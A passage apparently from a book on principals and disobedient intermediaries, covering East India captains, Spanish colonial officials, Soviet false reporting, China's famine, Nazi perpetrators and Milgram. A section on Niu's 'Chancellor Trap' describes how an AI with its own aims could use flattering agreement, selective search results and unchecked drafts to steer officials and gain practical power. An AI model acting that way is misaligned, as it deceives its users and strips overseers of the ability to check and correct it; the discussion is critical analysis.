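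Captains did not record their private trade in the company's books, so Erikson and Bearman had to infer it. They assembled data on 4,572 voyages from 1601 to 1833, using logs, journals, ledgers and letters. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than average for its season and also doubled back to an earlier port. They ignored simple back-and-forth trips between two ports, because the company sometimes rented ships out for these. By this measure, 288 of the 1,070 voyages they classified between 1680 and 1764 were private trade.

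One check on the measure was the captains' experience. A private trader needed to know local officials, customs duties and bribes, so he should have been more familiar with the regions on his route.

| Regions on the route that the captain already knew | Voyages | Share classed as private trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 26% |
| One | 367 | 18% |
| Two | 254 | 30% |
| Three | 105 | 38% |
| Four or more | 41 | 66% |

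From the second row down, the pattern fits what one would expect if the measure worked. But in the first row, captains who knew none of the regions were classed as private traders more often than captains who knew one. Erikson and Bearman explain that novices often missed the season through inexperience, so some of those 79 voyages were probably just badly run.

They then mapped the ports as a network, linking two ports if a ship had sailed between them, and removed the private voyages. In the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728, this split the company's Asian network in two. In the first of these periods, the ports of India lost their connection with those of Indonesia. When Erikson and Bearman instead removed the same number of other voyages to the same destinations, the network held together better. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that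 later became part of the network.

The comparison is biased in favour of private trade. A ship that stays for a long time and doubles back tends to visit more ports, so removing its voyage removes more links in the network, whatever its captain was doing there. The result shows convincingly that long, wandering voyages held the network together, but the claim that captains wandered for private profit depends on the classification, which is less certain.

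Erikson and Bearman argue that the company gained in the long run, because a connected network carried news of prices and gave it several sources for the same goods. They consider whether the directors planned this, or noticed it and chose not to interfere, but the complaints, the late fees and the attempts to speed captains up make either unlikely. Erikson and Bearman measured connections between ports, not the company's profits, so the size of the gain is unknown. The captains could not have built the network alone. They used the company's ships, crews, warehouses and protection, and moved into a trade that the company had decided to leave.

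The company's gain also doesn't reflect what some captains were trading. In November 1752 Henry Kent left England on the *Dragon*, bound for Bengal. He stopped for months in Madagascar, where he traded guns and alcohol for enslaved people, took 74 aboard, put down a revolt and received another 71 from a second company ship. The company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Kent then missed his season, and his employers had to wait an extra year. Erikson and Bearman could not find out what happened to the people he carried.

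### Closer control, from Batavia

The Dutch East India Company ran its Asian business from a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, and was unwilling to let individuals share in the country trade as the English company did. Its governors issued yearly notices against private trade, although the courts seldom tried anyone. In Erikson and Bearman's account, officials at Batavia concentrated on the income they already had, failed to pursue direct trade with China and diverted profits to themselves. The English company eventually overtook the Dutch one.

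The two companies differed in many other ways, so this one comparison cannot establish that looser control worked better. It does show that moving the supervisor closer to the work did not remove the problem. The officials in Batavia knew more about Asia than the directors in Amsterdam did, but they were intermediaries too, with their own reasons to keep things as they were.

*Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef, 2017) has much better data on the company's sailors. It uses the personnel records of more than half a million seafarers from 1700 to 1796 to study what kept men from deserting. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company treated private trade as subordinate to its chain of command. When it put private trade above that chain, social bonds did more to keep men in service.

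A likely reason is that monitoring works only if the person responsible for it makes the effort. An officer whose main concern is his own cargo has less reason to watch the crew, just as a supervisor whom nobody checks lets her workers slack off. A sailor's loyalty to the people around him depends less directly on the officer's attention. However, desertion is only one kind of disobedience, and a sailor who stays aboard can still smuggle goods in his sea chest.

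### "I obey but do not comply"

Captains hid their disobedience because they had no accepted way to tell the directors that an order was bad. Senior officials in Spain's American empire had an accepted reply to a harmful or impossible royal order, *obedezco pero no cumplo* ("I obey but do not comply"). *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018), a translation of a 1960 article, explains how this worked.

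The formula drew on the Roman legal idea that a ruler cannot will an injustice, so if an order would cause one, the king must have lacked some fact about local conditions. The official said "I obey" to accept the king's right to give the order, and "I do not comply" to take responsibility for delaying it until the king knew more. He had to justify himself at once to the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies from Spain. The Council could change the order or send it again unaltered. The official could suspend it a second time and hope everyone would forget it. An exchange of letters took one to two years, so two suspensions could delay an order for up to four years. Officials who misused the formula risked a reprimand, demotion, dismissal or prison.

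Phelan's main example comes from Mexico, where an epidemic between 1576 and 1579 had killed a great many Indigenous people. Colonists still expected the survivors to grow food and put up buildings for them. In 1601 and 1609 the Crown ordered a drastic cut in this forced labour. The viceroys (the king's governors) and the high court understood the reasons for it but feared the cities would starve, so they acknowledged the Crown's authority but did not carry out the orders.

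They may have been right about the danger of famine. But the colonists who lived off the labour also had a strong interest in having the orders suspended, and the people the king had meant to protect suffered as a result. When officials can object to orders on grounds of local knowledge, the locals they listen to have the most influence.

The Crown had ways to check what officials told it. Treasury officers, judges and bishops all wrote to the Council directly, and their overlapping responsibilities often led them to quarrel and report on one another. When an official left his post, a judge held a public inquiry into his conduct. The Council could also order a secret inspection at any time. The Marquis of Montesclaros, a viceroy of Peru, compared these investigations to gusts of wind in the street, which raise dust and rubbish and make everyone cover their heads. Phelan thinks the Council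 saw the investigations differently, because even occasional punishment kept officials alert to what it really wanted.

Phelan also argues that the wide gap between law and practice in the empire was necessary to the system. The Council's orders often conflicted, so nobody could have obeyed them all. Officials chose which to enforce, and the Council chose which failures to punish. Phelan calls this a working hypothesis and offers little new evidence for it. It also explains success a bit too easily, since almost any ignored law could count as healthy flexibility. The historian Alejandro Cañeque, in a book reviewed on the history site Not Even Past, cautions against judging this bureaucracy by modern ideas of bureaucracy. Reading the formula as simple contempt for the law overlooks that it was a recognised legal procedure.

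Unlike the English captain, the Spanish official had to report what he was doing, which is useful to a principal. The king did not get his labour reform, but he knew that it had failed and why his officials objected. The directors in London knew that a ship was late but had to guess what its captain was doing.

### If the letters had arrived at once

An AI system directing people overseas could exchange messages with them in seconds. In the example of the merchant and the £100 fraud, this would remove the two-year delay before dismissal. For a merchant living on his salary, the expected cost of the fraud would rise from £32 to £40, so he would still profit from it. Instant access to the accounts would help more if it also raised the chance of detection from one in five to one in two. The expected cost would then reach £100, just enough to deter him. He would still want the money, though,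 and would have a reason to look for whatever the accounts did not cover.

An AI that managed to enforce every sailing date might also have hurt the East India Company. The Company would have saved the late fees, but its captains would probably have found fewer new ports. Even with faster messages, nobody in London could have predicted which late captains would find a useful harbour and which would only run up costs.

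Instant messages would change the Spanish procedure most. An official in Mexico could suspend a decree and get an answer the same afternoon, which would make honest objections much less trouble for both sides. But much of the official's power came from the slow post, because a suspended order stayed suspended for at least a year while he waited for a reply. With an AI in the Council's place, he would have to comply or openly refuse the same day.

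## Soviet factories and Chinese harvests: false reports to the top

The East India Company's captains hid their private trade by leaving it out of the company's books, but a Soviet factory director had to report an output figure every month, and his pay and career depended on it. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities for the economy. Planners turned these into output targets for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. A director whose factory fell one percentage point short of its monthly target lost a bonus usually worth 20% to 50% of his salary, according to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of Soviet accounting fraud from 1943 to 1962.

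Many managers therefore reported goods they had not produced to cover the shortfall. Russians called these false additions *pripiski*, or "add-ons". State plans had the force of law, so padding the reports was a crime.

### Why managers hid what they could do

Beating the target also caused trouble, because planners tended to raise the next one. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors in a good year and 100 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Its target is 100, and the director earns a bonus of 30% of his salary for reaching the target and a further 10% for making 120. If he makes 120 and the planners then raise the target to 120, he will miss it in every bad year. He gains 10% of his salary once and loses an average of 15% in every later year, so he does better to make 100 tractors and hide that the factory can make more.

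Spare capacity also helped a factory cope when supplies failed to arrive, but only if the planners did not know about it, since they would have ordered the factory to use it. Harrison's cases include a cotton farm in Uzbekistan with undeclared fields and a textile factory with more machines than its plan allowed.

Managers who lied were just as careful not to look too successful. In the 16 cases where investigators noted the false figure a manager reported, the lowest figure was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. Moscow could therefore receive much the same figure from a factory that had fallen far short of its plan as from one that could have made a fifth more.

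### How they covered a shortfall

A false delivery report was risky because the customer would notice that the goods had not arrived. The manager needed silence from the customer and often from local party officials, who also wanted to report success.

In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, told Moscow that it had completed its August plan on time. It had needed until mid-September, so 44% of the September plan was still undone on 30 September. The provincial party secretary knew this and gave the director until 5 October to catch up. On 2 October the factory reported that it had completed 100.3% of the September plan, but it didn't finish the work until the 15th. The minister then congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they had not earned the prize, and Harrison thinks their grumbling probably exposed the scheme.

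Other managers did not intend to catch up. In the last days of 1960, Chelyabinsk's leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although the buildings had no floors, plaster or heating, and some had no roofs.

Farms ran the most elaborate schemes. In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine "sold" the state 2,000 tons of potatoes at 340 rubles a ton and promised to store them until spring. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. These transactions let the farms meet their sales target and the state buying office meet its trade target, but no potatoes were delivered, the farms lost 720,000 rubles, and workers in eastern Ukraine went hungry.

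### Conspirators and punishments

Harrison drew on summaries of 59 trials from 1946–47 and on 88 cases that party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. The trials averaged about three defendants, and the party investigations found an average of about five guilty people, with 76 in the largest case. Schemes like the one in Ovruch typically needed more than twelve people. The average fraud hid a shortfall of a fifth to a quarter of the plan. Former Soviet officials had told earlier researchers that cheating was widespread but usually small, so these cases were probably larger than most.

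Harrison also argues that middle-sized groups were best at avoiding detection, because they were big enough to agree on a consistent story and small enough to stay loyal. The evidence is that the records contain fewer of them than a standard statistical curve would predict. This inference assumes that all conspiracies, including undetected ones, follow that curve. Groups of three to five also account for 34 of the party cases, which is too many to call a gap in the records.

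Punishment was either severe or slight. During a campaign that began in 1946, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people they tried, usually sent those convicted to prison, and sentenced four to death. Each extra conspirator added about a year to the longest sentence in a case. At other times the party was lenient. Four-fifths of the cases it handled itself ended in a transfer to another job or something milder, and the penalty was not measurably related to the size of the fraud.

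The party had reasons for this. Experienced managers were scarce, and their superiors had often taken part in the false reporting. Sometimes the target had been impossible, and letting a manager lie was easier than admitting that. But in the warehouse example from the introduction, a worker stays honest only if lying is likely enough to be punished, and a rare campaign does little to raise that likelihood.

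### Allowing for lies

A principal who expects lies can try to correct for them. If every factory overstates its output by 5%, the planners can reduce the reported total to match. The economist Alec Nove suggested in 1956 that Soviet managers probably cheated about as much in one year as in the next, so growth figures would be roughly right even if the totals were too high.

Harrison found three waves of fraud. The largest came at the end of the 1950s, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised that the country would match American meat consumption by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, made ambitious promises about meat deliveries, and other provinces copied him. Officials slaughtered huge numbers of livestock and sold the same meat to the state more than once by passing it between provinces. The scheme collapsed when too many provinces were doing this at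 once, and Larionov shot himself. Harrison points out that meeting the target honestly would have been worse for consumers in the end, because Riazan would have had to slaughter even more of its animals.

### From false harvests to famine

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China and multiply its harvests within a few years. Local officials competed to report record yields. In June a commune in Henan province claimed about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, when a very good modern field yields around ten. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists how much 22 provinces exaggerated their 1958 harvests, from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong.

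China's leaders knew that the figures were too high. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tons that already allowed for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Reports were 13% too high in one province and 308% too high in another, so no single discount could have corrected them.

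The false figures became deadly because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) explains that officials had to buy 80% to 90% of whatever a farm produced beyond its own needs. For example, if a village grew 100 tonnes and needed 80 for food and seed, the state would take 16 of the 20 surplus tonnes at the 80% rate, and the village would have enough. If officials reported 150 tonnes, the surplus would appear to be 70 and the state would take 56, leaving the village with 44 tonnes, little more than half of what it needed.

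That exaggeration is milder than the national one, which He and Wu put at 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959. The state took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although output had fallen by 13%. When farmers could not deliver, officials accused them of hoarding and searched their homes. The central government, however, was worried about a surplus. In 1959 it cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth and exported 4.16 million tons, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Estimates of rural deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2014).

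### What Beijing knew

The central government may have kept taking grain because it did not know people were starving, or it may have known. Fan and colleagues tried to find out by comparing decisions at two levels. Beijing decided how much grain should leave each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to villages. Beijing saw little of the resale figures. By 1959 provincial officials were selling more back where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not start to favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

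This shows what each level did, but a government that knew about the famine and did not care could have behaved the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao depended on the peasants' support and reversed his policies once he accepted how bad things were. That is plausible but hardly conclusive. They also mention that a few local officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials reported that the problem was under control.

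Meng and colleagues argue instead that the system for collecting grain was too inflexible to respond to a bad harvest. Yet after floods in 1954, the state cut the amount it took from Hubei province by 450,000 tons, to 1.5 million. Fan and colleagues found that collections followed harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. Both explanations can be true, because a rigid quota does more harm when the estimate behind it is false.

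Beijing had also closed off most other ways of finding out. It had banned private grain markets, so a shortage could not show up as rising prices. Newspapers celebrated the reported record harvests, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial offices to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

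In October 1960 Mao learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan. He then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area in early 1961 and came back convinced that the famine was widespread. The government soon began importing grain and taking less from the provinces.

### Ambition, fear and orders from above

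The best-known study of the officials' motives is *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011). It relies on a detail of party rank that *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) explains. The Politburo had about 20 members, mostly veterans of the revolution, so full members of the Central Committee, the next rank down, had little hope of joining it. Alternate members, one rank lower, could realistically become full members, so they had more to gain by pleasing Mao.

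Kung and Chen compared provinces run by alternate members with provinces run by full members. In the alternates' provinces, the excess procurement ratio, which measures how much more grain than usual the state took, was about 3% higher, and there were about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people.

These figures are now in serious doubt. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), an expression of concern by the editors of the American Political Science Review, warns that the article might contain errors that "make the core findings unreliable". It lists misreported statistical models and wrongly calculated indicators, and the original data are no longer available. It refers readers to two articles from 2014 that discuss the errors. One of these, Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compares officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership,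 and finds a difference in procurement three times the average difference. But China had only about thirty provinces, so few of their leaders can have been close to the line.

The evidence about fear is broader. Shortly before the Great Leap, the party had branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them officials. Across about 1,400 counties, He and Wu found that those with more victims of this purge later exaggerated their harvests more, handed over more grain and had more famine deaths. Because these counties might already have differed in other ways, He and Wu also compared counties that came under Communist control slightly earlier and slightly later in the civil war. The later group had more purge victims and more famine deaths. The date of the takeover could also have affected local government in other ways, but this comparison is still better evidence than the simple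 correlation.

Some of the distortion began in Beijing, because officials who reported impossible harvests were often repeating the central government's own targets. In 1958 it gave most counties targets for grain yields based on their location, and all of the targets look unrealistic. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2019) uses differences between neighbouring areas to show that higher targets led to more excessive procurement and famine.

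### Emperors and ministers

Mao's officials adjusted their reports to suit him. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) focuses more on rulers who lose power to the people who prepare their information, and Niu argues that governments using AI risk the same loss. The ruler keeps the right to decide, which Niu calls *auctoritas*, while the people who process the information acquire *potestas*, the power to govern in practice.

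Niu describes three cases from imperial China. Late in the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse, then prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chancellor in 1380 to rule alone, but the paperwork was too much for one person. Secretaries began attaching to each document a proposed reply, which the emperor could approve or replace in red ink. According to the dynasty's official history, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

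In Niu's comparison, the AI system is the minister and the human officials who use it are the emperor. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, which can teach the models to agree with their users as Zhao Gao's courtiers agreed with him. Search software selects the few documents an official reads. AI systems also write fluent drafts that take seconds to approve but hours to check. In 2023 a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. An AI with its own aims could use agreement, selective search results and unchecked drafts to turn an official into its intermediary, who would supply the formal authority it lacked.

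The history supports only part of this argument. The Qin emperor could see the deer, and he laughed and told Zhao Gao that Zhao was mistaken. Zhao Gao's hold over the court came from his power to prosecute people, which an AI that summarises documents does not have. The Tang eunuchs also commanded palace troops. The Ming secretaries fit the argument best, because their influence came from drafting. But an emperor would also have approved every draft if the secretaries had proposed only what they expected him to want.

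The Great Leap shows that controlling what a ruler knows does not always let officials govern in his place. Provincial officials controlled almost everything Beijing knew about the harvest and could mislead Mao, but they still feared him and carried out his policies. Mao was also able to find out more once he decided to look, although by then millions of people had died.

Niu adds a statistical test of ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. After a country put more of its public services online, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there. Digital governments might be hiding their failures or having fewer of them, and Niu accepts that the data cannot show which. The test has only 80 observations and its main result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so it adds little to the historical argument.

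The more convincing claim is that a ruler who cannot check what a minister says cannot correct it either. AI may be worse than a human minister in this respect, because an emperor could ask a rival official for a second opinion, but a government that uses the same model in every office may find the same omissions everywhere. Niu suggests making such systems record the documents they found but left out, so that a reviewer can look for a pattern.

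### When the AI reads the reports

An AI principal could compare every delivery note with railway records, shop sales and bank balances, which no Soviet ministry had the staff to do. It would have had a good chance of catching the farms in Ovruch, which lost 720,000 rubles on potatoes that no train had carried.

Cross-checking reports is much less useful when one person controls them all. If five people decide independently whether to lie, and each has a 50% chance of lying, the chance that they all lie is about 3%. If all five follow a party secretary who has a 50% chance of telling them to lie, the chance that they all lie is 50%, and asking five more of his subordinates does not reduce it.

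Satellite images could give an AI some evidence that local officials had not altered, and would have made a reported rice harvest of 450 tonnes per hectare hard to believe. They would not show how much grain was inside a storehouse, so the AI would have to rely on what people entered, photographed or said. A photograph of full sacks does not show what is in them or whether they were borrowed for the day. Mao could send bodyguards to their own villages because he trusted them and they knew what the places normally looked like. An AI system would need to find similar people who were less afraid of giving it bad news than the provincial officials were of giving it to Mao.

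## Persecution under Nazi rule: officials who obeyed, went further or evaded

The sceptical reply in the introduction assumes that people will refuse or expose orders they find abhorrent. The Nazi persecution of the Jews is the hardest case for that argument. The persecution depended on policemen, railway staff, doctors and town clerks, most of whom did what the regime asked. Some went well beyond their orders, a minority avoided taking part, and a few people warned or hid the victims.

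### Guessing what Hitler wanted

Hitler gave his government few clear instructions. *Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) quotes an adjutant who recalled that Hitler appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading documents and thought many problems sorted themselves out if nobody interfered. The cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938. That October Hans Lammers, the ministers' only link to Hitler, had to beg for an appointment to report on urgent business that had been piling up since early September. Hitler kept appointing special commissioners who answered directly to him, so several offices often claimed the same job.

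Kershaw argues that this disorder made the government's policies more extreme. Everyone knew Hitler's broad aims, such as removing Jews from Germany and winning a "racial struggle" in the east. An official who wanted promotion, or more power than a rival office, could propose a measure that served those aims and be fairly sure of approval afterwards. Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the food ministry, described the practice in a speech in February 1934. He said that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended from above, so it was everybody's duty to "work towards the Führer". He added that those who did it well would one day see their work suddenly become law.

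In the parts of Poland that Germany annexed in 1939, Hitler asked only that the regional party chiefs be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to reach that goal first. In May 1942 Greiser recommended killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and would help foreign propaganda, and they wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser thought consulting him was unnecessary, because Hitler had told him when they last discussed the Jews to proceed according to his "own judgement". Greiser had already recommended killing 100,000 Jews on that basis.

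Kershaw calls Hitler an "enabler", because his known wishes protected officials who acted on them. The killing of disabled people in Germany, for example, went ahead with little paperwork. Hitler refused to issue a law or decree, and the officials who needed written authority got a few lines typed on his private headed paper. By mid-1941 the programme had killed more than 70,000 people.

In most of the earlier cases, the intermediaries' own interests conflicted with what the principal wanted, whereas Greiser's ambition gave him a reason to do what Hitler wanted. Hitler did not have to think of the measure, explain it or check that Greiser was making an effort, and the rivalry between Greiser and Forster gave them both a reason to go further.

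Kershaw stretches the idea to cover a shopkeeper who cast doubt on a competitor's "Aryan" descent and people who denounced neighbours to the secret police to settle a score. They helped carry out Hitler's aims, though many cared little about them. Because the idea covers so many motives, it explains how the regime could use almost anyone's, but it does not predict who would refuse. Hitler was also directly involved. He approved the pogrom of November 1938, which his propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels had instigated, and he personally laid down brutal guidelines for the occupation of Poland.

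### The offer at Józefów

Unlike Greiser, who volunteered, the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 received an order, along with an unusual chance to get out of it. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, reconstructs what happened from court records that include the interrogations of 210 former members. Such battalions had about 500 men. Most of the men in Battalion 101 came from Hamburg and had working-class jobs. Their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

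Early on 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered them at the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. With tears in his eyes, he told them that they had orders to send the young men to a labour camp and to shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and elderly people. He then said that any of his older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, and Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others then stepped forward and handed in their rifles. A reserve lieutenant who owned a timber business had asked for a different assignment the day before, and received one.

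More men dropped out during the day. Several asked a sergeant for other work and got it, though a captain refused the same request. Some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy, and some fired past their victims on purpose. Most kept shooting until the evening. In *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in the *Montréal Review* in 2024), Browning estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

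These men suffered little for refusing. The lieutenant told Trapp that he would take no part in future actions without an explicit order, went home to Hamburg that November and was later promoted. The first man to step forward went on nearly every operation against partisans but was left out of the hunts for Jews in hiding. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion. Browning adds that in 45 years of post-war trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment defendants said they had feared.

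The refusals did not save the people of Józefów either. Browning concludes that Trapp's "extraordinary offer did not matter", because his battalion killed the people it had orders to kill, as other battalions did. A single refusal could stop the Oakland programme, but the massacre could go ahead as long as enough men took part. If a fifth of a battalion of 500 refused, 400 remained, and when the shooting at Józefów fell behind schedule, officers brought in a company that had been guarding the market place. Trapp could have delayed the killing more than any of his men, but he passed the order on, though he complained bitterly and wept.

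The men could disobey more easily when nobody was watching them. At Józefów most avoided shooting infants, although they had been ordered to shoot them, and no officer intervened. Some men who had served in firing squads said they had let people hide or escape during later round-ups. These accounts come from the men, who had good reason to exaggerate.

### Pressure from comrades, or hatred of Jews?

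Browning puts most weight on conformity. A man who stepped out looked weak in front of comrades he had to live with, and several men admitted they had not wanted to seem cowardly. Careers mattered too. The timber merchant and another man who refused both said they had businesses at home and did not need promotion in the police.

The work also became easier for the men to bear after Józefów. The battalion mostly surrounded ghettos and forced people onto trains to Treblinka, where the killing took place out of sight. Auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did much of the worst violence. These round-ups sent far more people to their deaths than the men had shot in the forest at Józefów, but decades later the men still spoke of Józefów with horror and dismissed the round-ups, saying they had only stood in the cordon.

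Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached a different conclusion. He argued that most Germans had absorbed an "eliminationist" antisemitism, a belief that Jews were a danger their country had to get rid of, and that the policemen killed because they thought it was right. On this view, few men accepted Trapp's offer because few wanted to. As evidence, Goldhagen pointed to cruelty that no order had required.

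The interrogations cannot settle the matter, because the investigators hardly asked about antisemitism and the men rarely brought it up. Admitting to race hatred would have been unwise, since German courts could treat it as a motive that made a killing murder. Browning leaves the question open in his 1991 essay. He later examined the battalion's training material and doubted that it had turned anyone into a killer. About two hundred issues of the police's ideological circulars contained relatively little about Jews, and one article was meant to reassure older reservists that their dull jobs were important.

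Goldhagen's explanation, that the men believed in the killing, does not easily account for their bitterness, heavy drinking and long silence about Józefów. Browning's explanation, conformity, can account for why a man took part, but not for why so few of the men thought shooting children more shameful than looking weak. Both explanations may be partly right, because a policeman could find the shooting sickening and still think that Jewish lives counted for little.

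### A leak in Denmark and two Dutch towns

About 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands died, according to Tammes (2020). *Mental illness severity and characteristics among holocaust survivor immigrants, Non-Holocaust immigrants*, a medical study that used historical estimates to group countries into bands, places both France and Denmark below 30%. Historians usually put the share at about 25% in France and 1% or 2% in Denmark.

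These countries differed in too many other ways for the totals to show the effect of what officials did. Germany placed the Netherlands under its own civilian administration, left France with a collaborating government at Vichy, and let Denmark's elected government stay in office until August 1943. Danish Jews were also only a short boat trip from neutral Sweden.

Denmark's Jews also had a warning. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German attaché in Copenhagen, learned when the round-up would begin and told Danish politicians, who passed the news on. Most of the country's Jews, more than 7,000 people, escaped to Sweden. Duckwitz's leak warned the victims before the police arrived, whereas a policeman who declined to shoot at Józefów only left the killing to others.

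Comparing places within one country removes many of the differences between countries. In *Protectors of Pluralism* (2019), the political scientist Robert Braun describes Almelo and Borne, two Dutch textile towns about five kilometres apart. German officers organised the round-ups in both towns with the help of local policemen. In Almelo, two Catholic chaplains hid Jews in their church and then housed them with trusted parishioners, and 42% of the town's Jews survived. Borne had three Catholic congregations but no successful rescue network, and 22% of its Jews escaped deportation.

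Catholics were a minority in Almelo and the majority in Borne. Braun thinks this mattered for two reasons. Minority leaders depend on tolerance themselves, so they sympathise more readily with other people under attack. Members of a minority also form a closed circle in which people know and trust one another, which makes it easier to organise in secret and harder for an informer to get in.

Braun (2016), in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, had already tested this idea with data on 93% of all Dutch Jews. He mapped their homes and the country's churches, then used statistical models to show that those who lived near a minority church were more likely to evade deportation. This held for Catholic churches in mainly Protestant regions and for Protestant churches in Catholic ones. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that living near a Catholic church in a Protestant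 area raised evasion by more than 20%.

Towns with minority churches might have been more tolerant anyway, so Braun also compared Jews within the same municipality, where anything that affected the whole town equally could not produce the result. He also used the spread of Catholicism outwards from a missionary centre at Delft, which gave him differences between places that had little to do with local attitudes during the war.

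Tammes's review of the book objects that Braun left out the date when deportations began in each place and the share of local policemen who collaborated. The comparisons within municipalities partly answer this, since everyone in a town had the same police force. His objection about Amsterdam is harder to answer. More than half of the country's Jews lived there, and no denomination had a majority, so the city fits poorly into a scheme of Catholic and Protestant places. The victims' own means mattered too, as *Surviving the Holocaust* reports that Jews in the highest social classes had better chances of survival in both Utrecht and Groningen.

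A policeman on a round-up could warn a family, search a house carelessly or search it thoroughly. Braun's results show much more about the people who hid Jews than about the policemen who looked for them. But they suggest that a sympathetic official or neighbour could achieve far more with a trustworthy group nearby, because people had to feed and house the fugitives for years and keep the secret.

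### Milgram's experiments and the person in the middle

Historians cannot rerun the day with the commander out of the room, but the psychologist Stanley Milgram did something close to this at Yale in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes how an experimenter told each participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks as part of a supposed study of learning. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The other person, called the "learner", was an actor and received no shocks. In this first version, 26 of 40 participants went up to 450 volts.

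Milgram ran more than twenty versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets.

| What happened in this version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The experimenter stayed in the room and the learner cried out from next door | 25 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and was available only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| The experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
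| Somebody else pressed the switches while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| The participant chose the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Each version had so few participants that small differences between versions are weak evidence. Two versions that differed only in which actors took part produced 26 and 20 obedient participants, so the gap between the telephone and recording versions could easily be chance. The drop from 25 to 9 when the experimenter left is too large to dismiss as chance.

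Some participants whom the experimenter directed by telephone assured him that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch, much as Soviet managers reported goods they had not made. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes research that suggests why. On average, about 55% of participants went to the end in versions where stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, compared with about 11% in versions where it did not. Many people seem to have continued because they could not face an argument.

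Milgram's participants obeyed less when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, whereas in Kershaw's account officials far from Hitler did more than he had asked. The intermediaries' own wishes explain the difference. Few of Milgram's participants wanted to hurt anyone. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that when they could choose the shock level themselves, they gave an average of less than 60 volts. Greiser shared Hitler's aim and stood to gain from serving it, so being left alone let him do more.

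When somebody else pressed the switch, 37 out of 40 participants obeyed, although they heard the same cries as the others and did a necessary part of the job. This is the most troubling result for anyone who counts on a long chain of people to stop a harmful order. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann had some participants pass on the experimenter's orders and others carry them out. The people who passed orders on obeyed more.

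In the Oakland arithmetic, every additional person is another chance for a plan to fail. These experiments suggest that this is much less true of a harmful order, because the people in the middle can tell themselves that they are not the ones doing the harm. If nearly all the reluctance is at the end of the chain, ten people passing the order along may offer little more protection than two, and at Józefów the men at the end were also the easiest to replace.

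Open disagreement was far more effective. Only one participant in ten continued after two others had refused, and one in five continued when the experimenters contradicted each other. At Józefów, too, the other men came forward only after the first had stepped out and Trapp had protected him. But hundreds of their comrades watched and stayed where they were, so one refusal does not always lead to many more.

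### What Milgram's participants thought they were doing

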